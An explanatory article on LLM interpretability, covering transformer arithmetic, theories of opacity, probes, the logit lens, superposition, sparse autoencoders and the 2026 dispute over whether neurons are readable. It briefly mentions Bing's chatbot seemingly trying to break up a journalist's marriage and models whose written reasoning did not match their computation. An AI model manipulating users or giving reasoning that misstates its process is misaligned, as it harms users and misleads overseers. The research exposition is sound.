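# Are large language models black boxes? What interpretability research can and cannot say about how they write

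## How a language model produces text, and what is hidden about it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next, selects one, adds it to the passage and repeats the computation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way. The program consists mostly of numbers, billions or even trillions of them. An automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, set their values by adjusting them over an enormous amount of text until the program's predictions were good.

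People often call these models black boxes, an engineering term for devices whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are hidden. But anyone with a copy of a model can read every number in it and record every intermediate result while it produces a sentence. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, notes in Scientific American's *How Does ChatGPT Think?*, first published in 2024, that researchers can examine every neuron in a network and run the network millions of times, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Still, Bau, who spent twenty years as a software engineer, is terrified that nobody, including the people who build these models, can explain their behavior the way someone at Google can usually explain why a website has dropped in the search rankings.

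We lack an explanation of a language model's behaviour that a person can follow, and this lack is usually called *opacity*. It is a different problem from lacking access to the data. *Mechanistic interpretability* research tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations, each of which is fairly simple arithmetic.

### From six words to a seventh

Nearly all large language models use the same design, the transformer, to continue a text such as "She poured the tea into the". The design dates from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out its mathematics step by step.

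The program first cuts the text into *tokens*, the units a model reads and writes. A token can be a whole word, a piece of one or a punctuation mark. *Understanding LLMs*, an online introduction to mechanistic interpretability, gives "inter" and "pret" as pieces of "interpret". The six words about the tea would probably make six tokens. Each token has a fixed number in the model's vocabulary, which can have more than 100,000 entries, and after this step the program handles only numbers. The model doesn't receive a word's spelling directly, which may be part of why models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry".

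The model uses each token's number to look up one row of a large table. That row, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, is the token's *embedding*. Training tends to give tokens with similar meanings, such as "see" and "look", similar embeddings. Both occurrences of "the" in the example have the same embedding, so the model needs a separate source of information about word order. Some models add another list of numbers for each position, while others include position in the attention step.

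The embeddings are the starting state of the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Ferrando and colleagues take this way of describing a transformer from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A large model has dozens of layers, and each layer contains two sorts of component, attention heads and a block of neurons. Every component takes the current list (after a rescaling that keeps the numbers in a manageable range), computes something from it and adds the result back:

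new list = old list + output of the attention heads + output of the neuron block

The attention heads act first, and the neuron block then works on the list they have updated. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that, in the standard design, the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. This is convenient for anyone studying a model, because whatever one part passes to another must appear in the residual stream.

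Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, never the reverse. The right continuation of the example depends on "poured" and "tea", but the embedding of the final "the" contains information about neither. An attention head multiplies the list at the current position by one matrix to get a *query*, and the list at every position so far by another matrix to get *keys*. It then scores each key against the query and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. At the final "the", a head might give "tea" a weight of 0.6 and "poured" 0.3, and spread the last 0.1 over the rest (the figures are invented). Two more matrices determine what the head copies from each of those positions, and the head adds the weighted sum to the stream at "the". Ferrando and colleagues therefore treat a head as two circuits, one for choosing which positions to read from and one for determining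 what to write.

The neuron block processes each position separately. It multiplies the list by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and uses a second matrix to convert the results into a list that can be added to the stream. A *neuron* is one of the units in the middle of this operation, and it has one value at each token. An *activation* is any number or list of numbers, including a neuron's value, that the model computes internally while it processes a particular text. Ferrando and colleagues describe an influential reading of the block as a kind of memory: the weights leading into a neuron detect a pattern, and the weights leading out are a fixed list that is added to the stream in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. *Understanding LLMs* reports that these blocks hold about two thirds of a model's weights. Researchers disagree about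 whether the pattern that activates a neuron is usually one a person could name.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the list at the final position into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. Because each component adds its output to the stream, researchers can split a logit into the amounts that individual heads and neuron blocks contributed directly, if they treat the final rescaling as fixed. The split leaves out indirect effects. A head in an early layer may add almost nothing directly to the score for "cup" but still strongly affect it through a later component that uses the head's output.

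A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. With a vocabulary of only three tokens, the arithmetic fits on the back of an envelope:

| Token | Logit | *e* to that power | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 2.0 | 7.39 | 66% | 86% | 50% |
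| pot | 1.0 | 2.72 | 24% | 12% | 30% |
| sink | 0.1 | 1.11 | 10% | 2% | 19% |

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding five to all three would change nothing. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is always about 2.7 times as probable. *Temperature* is a setting that divides every logit before this step. At 0.5, the logits become 4.0, 2.0 and 0.2, the gaps double, and "cup" takes most of the probability. At 2, the gaps halve and "sink" becomes a real possibility.

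The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, a step called *sampling*. At the ordinary temperature of 1, it would pick something other than "cup" about one time in three. Because the draw is random, the same model with the same parameters can produce two quite different stories from the same prompt. Under *greedy decoding*, the program always takes the most probable token instead. Both methods run outside the network, in a few lines of conventional code.

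Suppose the program draws "cup". It appends the token, and the text now has seven tokens. The whole computation, from the embeddings to the logits, is one *forward pass*, and each new token requires another. The program keeps the keys and other attention results from earlier positions, so it only has to compute the newest position. The loop continues until the program draws a token that marks the end of the text or reaches a length limit. The probability of an entire passage is the product of the probabilities at each step. If "cup" had a probability of 0.66 and a full stop after it had a probability of 0.5, the probability of both together was 0.33. The loop doesn't store a draft of the sentence, but the activations at one token might still carry information about words several tokens ahead, and only experiments can settle whether they do.

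Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, explained on O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World* that such a model first produces text in which it tries an answer, checks it and perhaps rejects it. The practice grew out of a prompting technique that a Google team named "chain-of-thought prompting" in 2022. Scientific American reprints one of the examples, in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after a prompt that showed only the bare answer to a similar problem. When the prompt included the working, the model wrote out its own and arrived at 9. Developers now train models to do this without the example. The model generates the reasoning in the same loop as any other text, and each token goes back into the input, where the attention heads can use it when the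 model produces the answer. Reading the reasoning is not the same as seeing the computation, and Ameisen mentions cases where the two did not match.

### How the numbers get their values

Programmers wrote all the steps above, but not the numbers in the matrices. These numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*, determine how a model turns input into output. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how training sets them. Researchers start with random values because they don't know how to choose good ones in advance. The model receives a snippet of text and predicts the next word, and a separate algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times.

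Suppose the training text continued with "pot", to which the model gave 24% in the table of probabilities. To work out the nudge, the standard method pushes the logit of "pot" up with a strength of 0.76 (1 minus 0.24), and pushes the logits of "cup" and "sink" down with strengths of 0.66 and 0.10, the probabilities the model gave them. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would help. The procedure contains no rules of grammar or facts about tea. Any arrangement of numbers that improves the predictions tends to survive, whatever form it takes.

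This first and longest phase is *pretraining*, and it produces a model that continues documents of any kind. Turning that model into an assistant takes further training. Developers typically show it examples of good answers, then have it write its own, which a human rater, another model or an automatic test scores. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. This changes some or all of the same parameters, so the new behaviour is not stored in a separate module that researchers could inspect. The finished model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities, such as the 66% for "cup", are no longer simply estimates of how often people on the internet would have written each token.

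Researchers say that language models are grown rather than built. Ameisen told O'Reilly that they are "almost grown", since nobody described by hand what should happen in each case. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, speaking to Quanta Magazine, compared them to a tomato plant, which a gardener waters and weeds around without knowing how it works. People choose a model's architecture, data and scoring, much as a gardener chooses seed and soil, but they don't design the mechanism that results. The comparison fits less well for access, because a gardener can't read the state of every cell in a plant, switch one off and replay what happened. Ameisen's team does roughly that with models, turning off a part and looking at what the model can no longer do. He compares the method to studying a mouse.

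### What people mean by "black box"

*Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) lists several problems that people call the black box, including opacity, unpredictability, difficulty with justification, lack of technical literacy and the size of the calculations. It adds that the phrase serves both as a diagnosis (nobody knows how the system works) and as a political complaint (the public cannot scrutinise it). *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes scientists who deliberately treat a model as a black box because its details do not matter for their purpose. The problems grouped under the term have different remedies, and it is easy to offer a remedy for one as if it solved another.

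Secrecy is the most obvious way a model can be hidden. A company that sells access to a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send text in and get text back. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of transparency in language models, applies the term "black box" to closed-weight models for this reason. It contrasts them with open-weight models, whose makers disclose the architecture, the parameters and "in some cases" the training data. The data often stays secret, so someone who downloads an open-weight model may still be unable to find out what it learned from. Nothing about a closed model is secret from the company's own staff, but they are no better placed than anyone else to give the explanation that Bau says is missing.

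A system can also be opaque to users because they lack technical knowledge. The sociologist Jenna Burrell called this "opacity as technical illiteracy" in a 2016 article that much of this literature cites, and *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) uses the same term. Most users face this kind of opacity with both closed and open-weight models, and a course in linear algebra would remove much of it.

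A model's weights are unintelligible even to experts who have them, and no course removes this difficulty. Burrell attributed it to a "mismatch" between optimisation over very many dimensions and the demands of human-scale reasoning. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, quotes Burrell's explanation. Creel sets aside secrecy and illiteracy to focus on the opacity that troubles skilled people. An engineer at Anthropic with Claude's weights and a student with a downloaded open model both face this problem.

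Philosophers already had a term for something close to this. Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations in 2009, defined a process as *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the epistemically relevant elements of the process. He called the opacity essential if the person's nature makes that knowledge impossible. A language model seems to qualify easily. Generating one token takes roughly one multiplication per parameter in a model that uses all of its parameters. At one multiplication a second, a person would need about 1,650 years to generate one token from a model with 52 billion parameters, the size of one that Anthropic studied in 2023.

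In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) argues that the definition leaves unclear which elements are "relevant". His objection concerns climate simulations but also applies well to language models. If the relevant elements are the layers of a transformer, there are only dozens of them and a person can know what each one put out, so the process is not opaque. If they are single multiplications, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart also considers a revision by the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, for whom a computation is opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand, but he finds it too narrow. He proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. This suits language models better because people rarely worry that the computer multiplied wrongly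 when it produced a sentence, and because it allows a model to be partly opaque.

Creel reaches a similar conclusion in replying to Humphreys, who had suggested that a computation would become transparent if it could be slowed down until a person could examine each step. She argues that someone who read every step might still not understand how the steps interact to produce the result, or how much each contributed. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

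*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns an input into an output. Creel notes that a machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns. For language models, researchers know the learning algorithm well, and they know its outline even for closed models. They don't know the learned algorithm, the strategy by which the trained network gets from "She poured the tea into the" to a high score for "cup". In this sense, open-weight models are black boxes as much as closed ones, even to someone who knows every line of their code.

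*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. Creel grants that we have this in one sense, because with the input and the weights we can trace every neuron's response, at least in a smaller network. But she thinks a map of the parts is of little use when the parts are tiny, simple and very numerous. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model has this limited structural transparency, as does the company that owns a closed model, but that company's customers have none.

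*Run transparency* is knowledge of how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the actual hardware and data. Open and closed models differ most here. A customer of a closed model may not see the full input, since the company can put its own instructions before the user's words, and cannot see the machines, which can also affect the text. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab that attributes varying results for the same request mainly to server load. Servers process requests in batches whose size changes with traffic, and the batch size can change the order in which the computer adds up rounded numbers. The resulting tiny difference can decide between two nearly tied tokens, and because the chosen token goes back into the input, two responses to the same request may have little in common a paragraph later. People who run an open-weight model on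 their own machines can prevent this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presents serving software that makes runs repeatable, even at temperatures above zero, if the user fixes the seed of the random draw. The average slowdown is about 34%. A researcher can therefore know everything about a run and have no idea of the strategy behind it, a separation that Creel describes.

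Being unpredictable is different from being hard to understand. Tomato growers can predict a crop without understanding how the plants grow, and someone can understand a process but be unable to predict its result without running it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for the journalist Kevin Roose and seemed to try to break up his marriage, and several researchers told Scientific American that rephrasing a question can drastically change a model's behaviour. The owner of an open-weight model can find out what it will write for any single prompt by running a copy with the same seed. Nobody can do that for all prompts, and a table of parameters gives no shortcut, so both open and closed models remain unpredictable in new situations. Closed models have a further disadvantage because their makers can replace them at any time, while a downloaded copy stays the same. *Practical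 Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* points out that developers may retrain systems within weeks or months, before anyone has finished a full review of the earlier version.

The same work holds that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice, because of their size, and in principle, because they form their own models of the patterns in the data. The point about size is hard to deny, but the claim about principle seems too strong for the argument given. If a system forms its own models, no designer wrote down an explanation, but someone might still find one afterwards. Creel argues for continuing the search, and for partial transparency where full transparency is impossible. So far, the search has produced some partial transparency. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) judges that existing methods explain parts of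 processes that are simpler than the abilities for which people admire these models, but still regards such work as indispensable.

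## Finding what internal states represent

When a model processes the final "the" in "She poured the tea into the", its residual stream might be a list of 4,000 numbers. Looking at the list doesn't show whether the numbers encode that the sentence is about a drink, that the subject is one person, or that a noun should come next. To find out, researchers need a way to translate the numbers.

### Linear probes

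A *linear probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls it the "dumbest possible technique" and illustrates it with an imaginary model of three neurons. A researcher runs the model on many texts about cats and averages the activations, which gives the direction [0.8, 0, 0.35]. To score a new text, the researcher multiplies each of its activations by the corresponding number in the direction and adds up the results. A text with activations [0.7, 0.2, 0.3] would score 0.665 and one with [0.1, 0.9, 0.1] would score 0.115, so the first text is more likely to be about cats.

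In practice, researchers usually train a probe on contrasting examples. Suppose someone wants to know whether the residual stream at "the" contains the number of the subject ("she" or "they"). She collects a few thousand sentences and labels each one 1 for singular or 0 for plural. She runs the model on all of them and records the list *x* at one layer and one position. A standard fitting procedure then searches for a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* that bring

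p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

as close as possible to the labels. Here *w·x* is the same sum of products as in the cat example, and *p* is the probe's probability that the subject is singular. The language model's own parameters don't change. Finally, she tries the probe on sentences that were not in its training set. If it is right 95% of the time when guessing would be right 50% of the time, the activations contain the number of the subject in a form that a weighted sum can extract. She can repeat this at every layer to see where the information becomes available.

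The restriction to a weighted sum matters because a larger network, used as a probe, might compute the answer itself. It could learn enough grammar to identify a plural subject from the words alone, and its success would then be evidence of what the probe can compute, not of what the model represents. One check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it learns those equally well, its success with the real labels is only weak evidence about the model.

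Some researchers restrict the probe further, to only a handful of neurons, a method called *sparse probing*. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used it to look for more than 100 properties of text in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and reported a great deal of interpretable structure in the neurons.

Even a very accurate probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. The fitting procedure adjusts *w* and *b* to match the labels without involving the model's later layers. Suppose the next layer of the three-neuron model multiplies the first neuron's value by 2 and the other two values by 0. The third neuron still helps the probe recognise cats, but lowering its value from 0.35 to 0 would not change the model's output.

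Real models can hold a lot of unused information of this kind. The stream at "tea" starts from that token's embedding, so a probe could probably learn to recover the number of letters in the word, although this need not affect the choice of "cup". A probe can also pick up something that is only correlated with the property of interest. If the singular sentences in the training set happened to be shorter, the probe may be measuring length. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and see whether the output changes. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be there in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

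### The logit lens

A researcher using a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. The *logit lens*, which a writer called nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, avoids this by relying on the matrix that the model already uses to convert the final residual stream into a score for every token.

The model normally uses that matrix only after its last layer, but the residual stream has the same length throughout, so a researcher can apply the matrix after any layer. They can take the list at the final "the" after layer 10 of 32, apply the final rescaling and the matrix, and turn the logits into probabilities with softmax. The result is the prediction the model would have made if the other 22 layers had added nothing. Doing this at every layer gives a sequence of predictions. In an invented example, the top token might be "same" after layer 10, "water" after layer 20, and "cup" after layer 30.

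The model makes only the last prediction in such a sequence. The researcher computed the earlier ones, so the sequence doesn't show the model changing its mind. The lens also converts everything in the stream into next-token predictions. At "the", for example, the stream may contain information about the subject that a later attention head needs, and the final matrix could turn it into a meaningless assortment of words.

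Early layers might also encode information differently from late ones, in which case applying the final matrix to them would give misleading results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested something close to this by moving the outputs of neurons to other layers. They found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it more plausible to read a middle layer with a matrix meant for the last one, though there are exceptions.

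The lens also works on single neurons. Multiplying the fixed list that a neuron adds to the stream by the final matrix shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does this for 20 randomly chosen neurons, and also compares each neuron's incoming weights with the token embeddings to see what activates it. It describes the neurons as encoding clear, specific concepts. But its model was a testbed for interpretability research, so we can't infer from this result how clear an ordinary model's neurons are.

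### Polysemanticity and superposition

Interpreting a network one neuron at a time, the obvious approach, is difficult because a single neuron can respond to several things that seem unrelated. This is called *polysemanticity*. If a neuron fired (had a high activation) whenever a text involved a dog and at no other time, it would be reasonable to say that it represented dogs. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a neuron that researchers found in one image model, which responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

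The leading explanation has been *superposition*, the hypothesis that models store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. A *feature* is a pattern of activation that researchers take to represent one property of the text or its meaning.

Imagine a model with two neurons that has to represent three features: tea, law and chess. The activations of two neurons define a point on a flat sheet, so each feature can be an arrow on the sheet. The best arrangement spaces the three arrows evenly, at 120 degrees to one another:

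tea = (1, 0)
law = (−0.5, 0.87)
chess = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are active, the model adds their arrows together. To measure how strongly tea is present, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in tea's arrow and adds the results, as a probe does. For arrows of length 1, this calculation gives 1 for an arrow with itself and −0.5 for two arrows 120 degrees apart.

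| Active features | Reading for tea | Reading for law | Reading for chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tea and law | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only tea is active, a layer that treats negative readings as zero gets exactly the right answer. When a text fully involves both tea and law, the reading for each is 0.5. A layer that uses only the tea reading can't distinguish this from a text where tea is half present on its own. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and the activations are the same as if the text involved none of them.

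Superposition therefore works well only if features are rarely active together. If each of the three features appeared independently in 1% of texts, about 1% of the texts containing any of them would contain more than one. Most properties of text are similarly rare; few passages are about chess, for example. Real models also have thousands of dimensions instead of two, which leaves room for many more directions than dimensions, with overlaps much smaller than 0.5.

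The first neuron in the example responds to all three features, positively to tea and negatively to the others. The second responds to law and chess. Someone who studied the neurons one at a time would find both polysemantic, although the model represents the features in an orderly way.

But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they can arise. The simplest requires only as many features as neurons. Suppose the two neurons represent just tea and law, with arrows at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each neuron responds to both features, but the arrows are at right angles, so each feature can be read without interference from the other. Two neurons are enough for two features, but the model has used directions that don't line up with its neurons. The other two possibilities are that the features are non-linear,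 so no fixed arrow corresponds to them, and that the model combines its activations in a way that doesn't divide into features at all.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a model does store features as overlapping directions, researchers need to find the directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that they train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

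f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list *x* contains the model's activations at one token, perhaps 512 numbers. The encoder turns it into a much longer list *f*, perhaps 4,096 numbers, one for each feature in the dictionary. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from *f*, and *x̂* is its attempt. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the two *b* terms are constants that training also sets. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the loss:

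loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by λ, which the researcher chooses. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every token, and the new description would be no easier to follow than the old one. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions that leave out more. The researcher must also hold the columns of W_dec to a fixed length, or training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to match. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a set number of the largest activations.

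In the tea example, an ideal dictionary would contain the three arrows. If the encoder used the same arrows and no constants, a text about tea would give readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU would turn these into 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder would rebuild the activations perfectly. For a text about both tea and law, the encoder would produce 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the rebuilt arrow would be half as long as it should be. No other choice of encoder weights gets every feature on its own and every pair right. Because pairs are rare, this error has little effect on training, so the autoencoder's description can be least accurate when a text combines ideas in an unusual way.

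Training doesn't label the features, so a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most and proposes a name for it. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* presented the method in 2023, using a very small model with 512 neurons. One feature found in that model seemed to stand for God.

In May 2024, Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. One of them responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and also to pictures of it. When the researchers held that feature at ten times its highest normal value and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. For about a day the public could talk to this altered version, "Golden Gate Claude", which steered conversations back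 to the bridge.

The demonstration gave stronger evidence than a probe can, because changing the feature changed what the model wrote. But the feature was hand-picked from a dictionary of millions, so the demonstration didn't show that the other entries were as clear or that the dictionary was complete. Sparse autoencoders later did badly in several practical tests. By 2024 or 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, different teams were reporting different dictionaries for the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might activate on text with no logical connection to religion.

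### The claim that neurons were readable all along

Sparse autoencoders are worth using only if the neurons themselves are hard to read. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they mostly are not. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. It rejects a view he helped to establish as a co-author of *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that made the cat-and-car neuron famous.

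The neuron is number 55 in a layer called 4e of InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google released in 2014. Cammarata went back to the grid of images that activate it, which he had seen hundreds of times, and wondered what one thing they had in common. He now thinks it detects a V shape, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a pool table's corner and the front of a bullet train also activate it, and round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that a dobermann's face doesn't activate it.

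The pool table is better evidence than the cats and cars, because nobody would have predicted it from the old description. But a vague enough description can fit almost any set of pictures. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. It would be useful to know how strongly the neuron responds to a plain V compared with a cat.

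*Zoom In* had also presented a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as superposition would predict. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination, so the dog neurons weren't storing it. He knows of no other published circuit in which a feature is spread across neurons this way and later recovered. Superposition could still be true, but it has lost its best-known example, which had convinced many people, including Cammarata.

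Cammarata's experiments with retrained image models are more direct. Superposition is supposed to happen when a network runs out of neurons, so smaller networks should mix more unrelated things. He trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that a neuron in the smaller versions covers a broader concept, such as all kinds of car, and that larger versions have separate neurons for particular cars. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original model's last layer. After he changed the architecture but kept the size and training data the same, he judged 99 to 100% of them interpretable. These results depend on his own judgement of what counts as interpretable, and they concern image models.

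For the mixtures that remain, he proposes a different cause, *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each meaning develops from an earlier one, whereas under superposition, knowing one of a neuron's meanings would tell you almost nothing about the others, because the network could have combined them in many equally good ways. *I Can See Everything*, thezvi's post on the essay and the reactions to it, quotes another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. Once he decoded the addresses, they turned out to contain "pr" words.

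The distinction matters a great deal for understanding how networks learn, but less for predicting what a neuron will do. Nobody who saw only the label "iy" would expect the neuron to respond to "do it yourself", so the label has to include such offshoots whichever account is right.

### What the percentages count

From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the model's "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

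A *pole* is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. In many current models, a neuron multiplies two numbers together:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

The lists *g* and *u* are two sets of incoming weights. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and reduces large negative ones almost to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor can make the activation either positive or negative. A positive activation adds the neuron's fixed list to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it. Quite different texts may cause positive and negative activations.

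Counting poles therefore gives a more favourable result than counting neurons. In the example with tea, law and chess, neither neuron responds to only one subject (0%), but three of the four poles do (75%). The first neuron's positive pole responds only to tea, and the second neuron's poles respond to law and chess respectively. The 90% is a share of poles, not neurons, though poles are still a reasonable unit because a later layer can treat the two signs differently.

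Many reports compare that figure with 1.7%, the share of neurons that Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI found interpretable in 2023 by its most generous measure. That project studied GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron from texts that activated it, then used the description to predict the neuron's activation at every token of other passages. The score measured how closely these predictions matched the actual activations. The 2026 audit instead assesses whether the things that activate a pole belong together. thezvi says that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

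The two standards can give different results for the same neuron, such as one that Cammarata associates with the Titanic. This neuron also activates weakly on stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. A description that mentioned only the Titanic would predict these weak activations badly and lose points under the 2023 method. Under the 2026 standard, they count as related extensions of one function. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how far an analyst goes into weak activations and on what counts as one thing, and warns against relying too heavily on the score.

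He has also studied GPT-2 XL again, and Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. With a sample that size, chance could shift the figure by only about four percentage points. The model's weights have not changed since 2019, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different standard. Nobody has published how much of the rise is due to each.

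### Evidence from other tests

Goodfire's promised companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which neurons are grouped into experts and each token goes to only a few experts. The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the active expert neurons to zero at every token, and the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. If weak activations matter so little on average, an analyst can concentrate on the strong ones, which are also easier to describe.

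They then used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions on new text. Given only a description, a judge model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, because random text is seldom about the neuron's subject, such as Colorado for one neuron in the paper. In a harder test, similar to the one from 2023, the researchers replaced a neuron with a simulation based on its description. In the range of strong activations, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text.

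This is better evidence than a person's impression that a set of examples belongs together. But it covers only one model, and Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also change the question somewhat, because they classify neurons mainly by what they do in the model's computation and treat similarity among the texts that activate them as secondary.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that seems polysemantic when judged by its inputs but not when judged by its output. It is active for questions about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it raises the score of the token "John". An automatic description of when the neuron activates did not mention John. Neurons added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases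 that Shone and Dunlap sampled. A neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions, so this figure doesn't show what share of neurons have one meaning.

Further evidence comes from transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that learn to imitate how a block of neurons transforms its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons. For these features, the neuron's activation almost perfectly predicted whether the feature would fire, with a median score of at least 0.977, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers could have found these features in the original network without training a transcoder, but other features had no such match. Sparse autoencoders have also found features that individual neurons did not show. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used them to separate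 what was mixed together in some early-layer neurons of the image model that Cammarata has reinterpreted.

### What labels would leave unexplained

Some reactions to the essay were ecstatic. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Most interpretability researchers were calmer. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

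Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were correct. He told Hindustan Times that understanding part of what a neuron does is no guarantee of a complete picture. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The reasoning is sound because a label describes one neuron across many texts, whereas the model's next token depends on which neurons are active together and how later layers combine them.

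The number of neurons involved is also very large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's sparsity test to 23 open models. This is the first post by a little-known group, which invites corrections, but the results are specific enough for others to check. It measured how many neurons a model must keep at each token so that its loss rises by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which agrees with the idea that larger models are sparser. But the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has so many more. The number also rose with size in the three other families compared, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

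Even with perfect labels, an explanation of why the largest Gemma 3 model wrote "cup" could begin with a list of 286,000 neurons. The great majority would have tiny effects, so a short summary might be enough for many purposes. But somebody would have to show which neurons could be left out for that particular word, because the 2.9% is an average over many tokens and would hardly change if a few unusual tokens went badly wrong.

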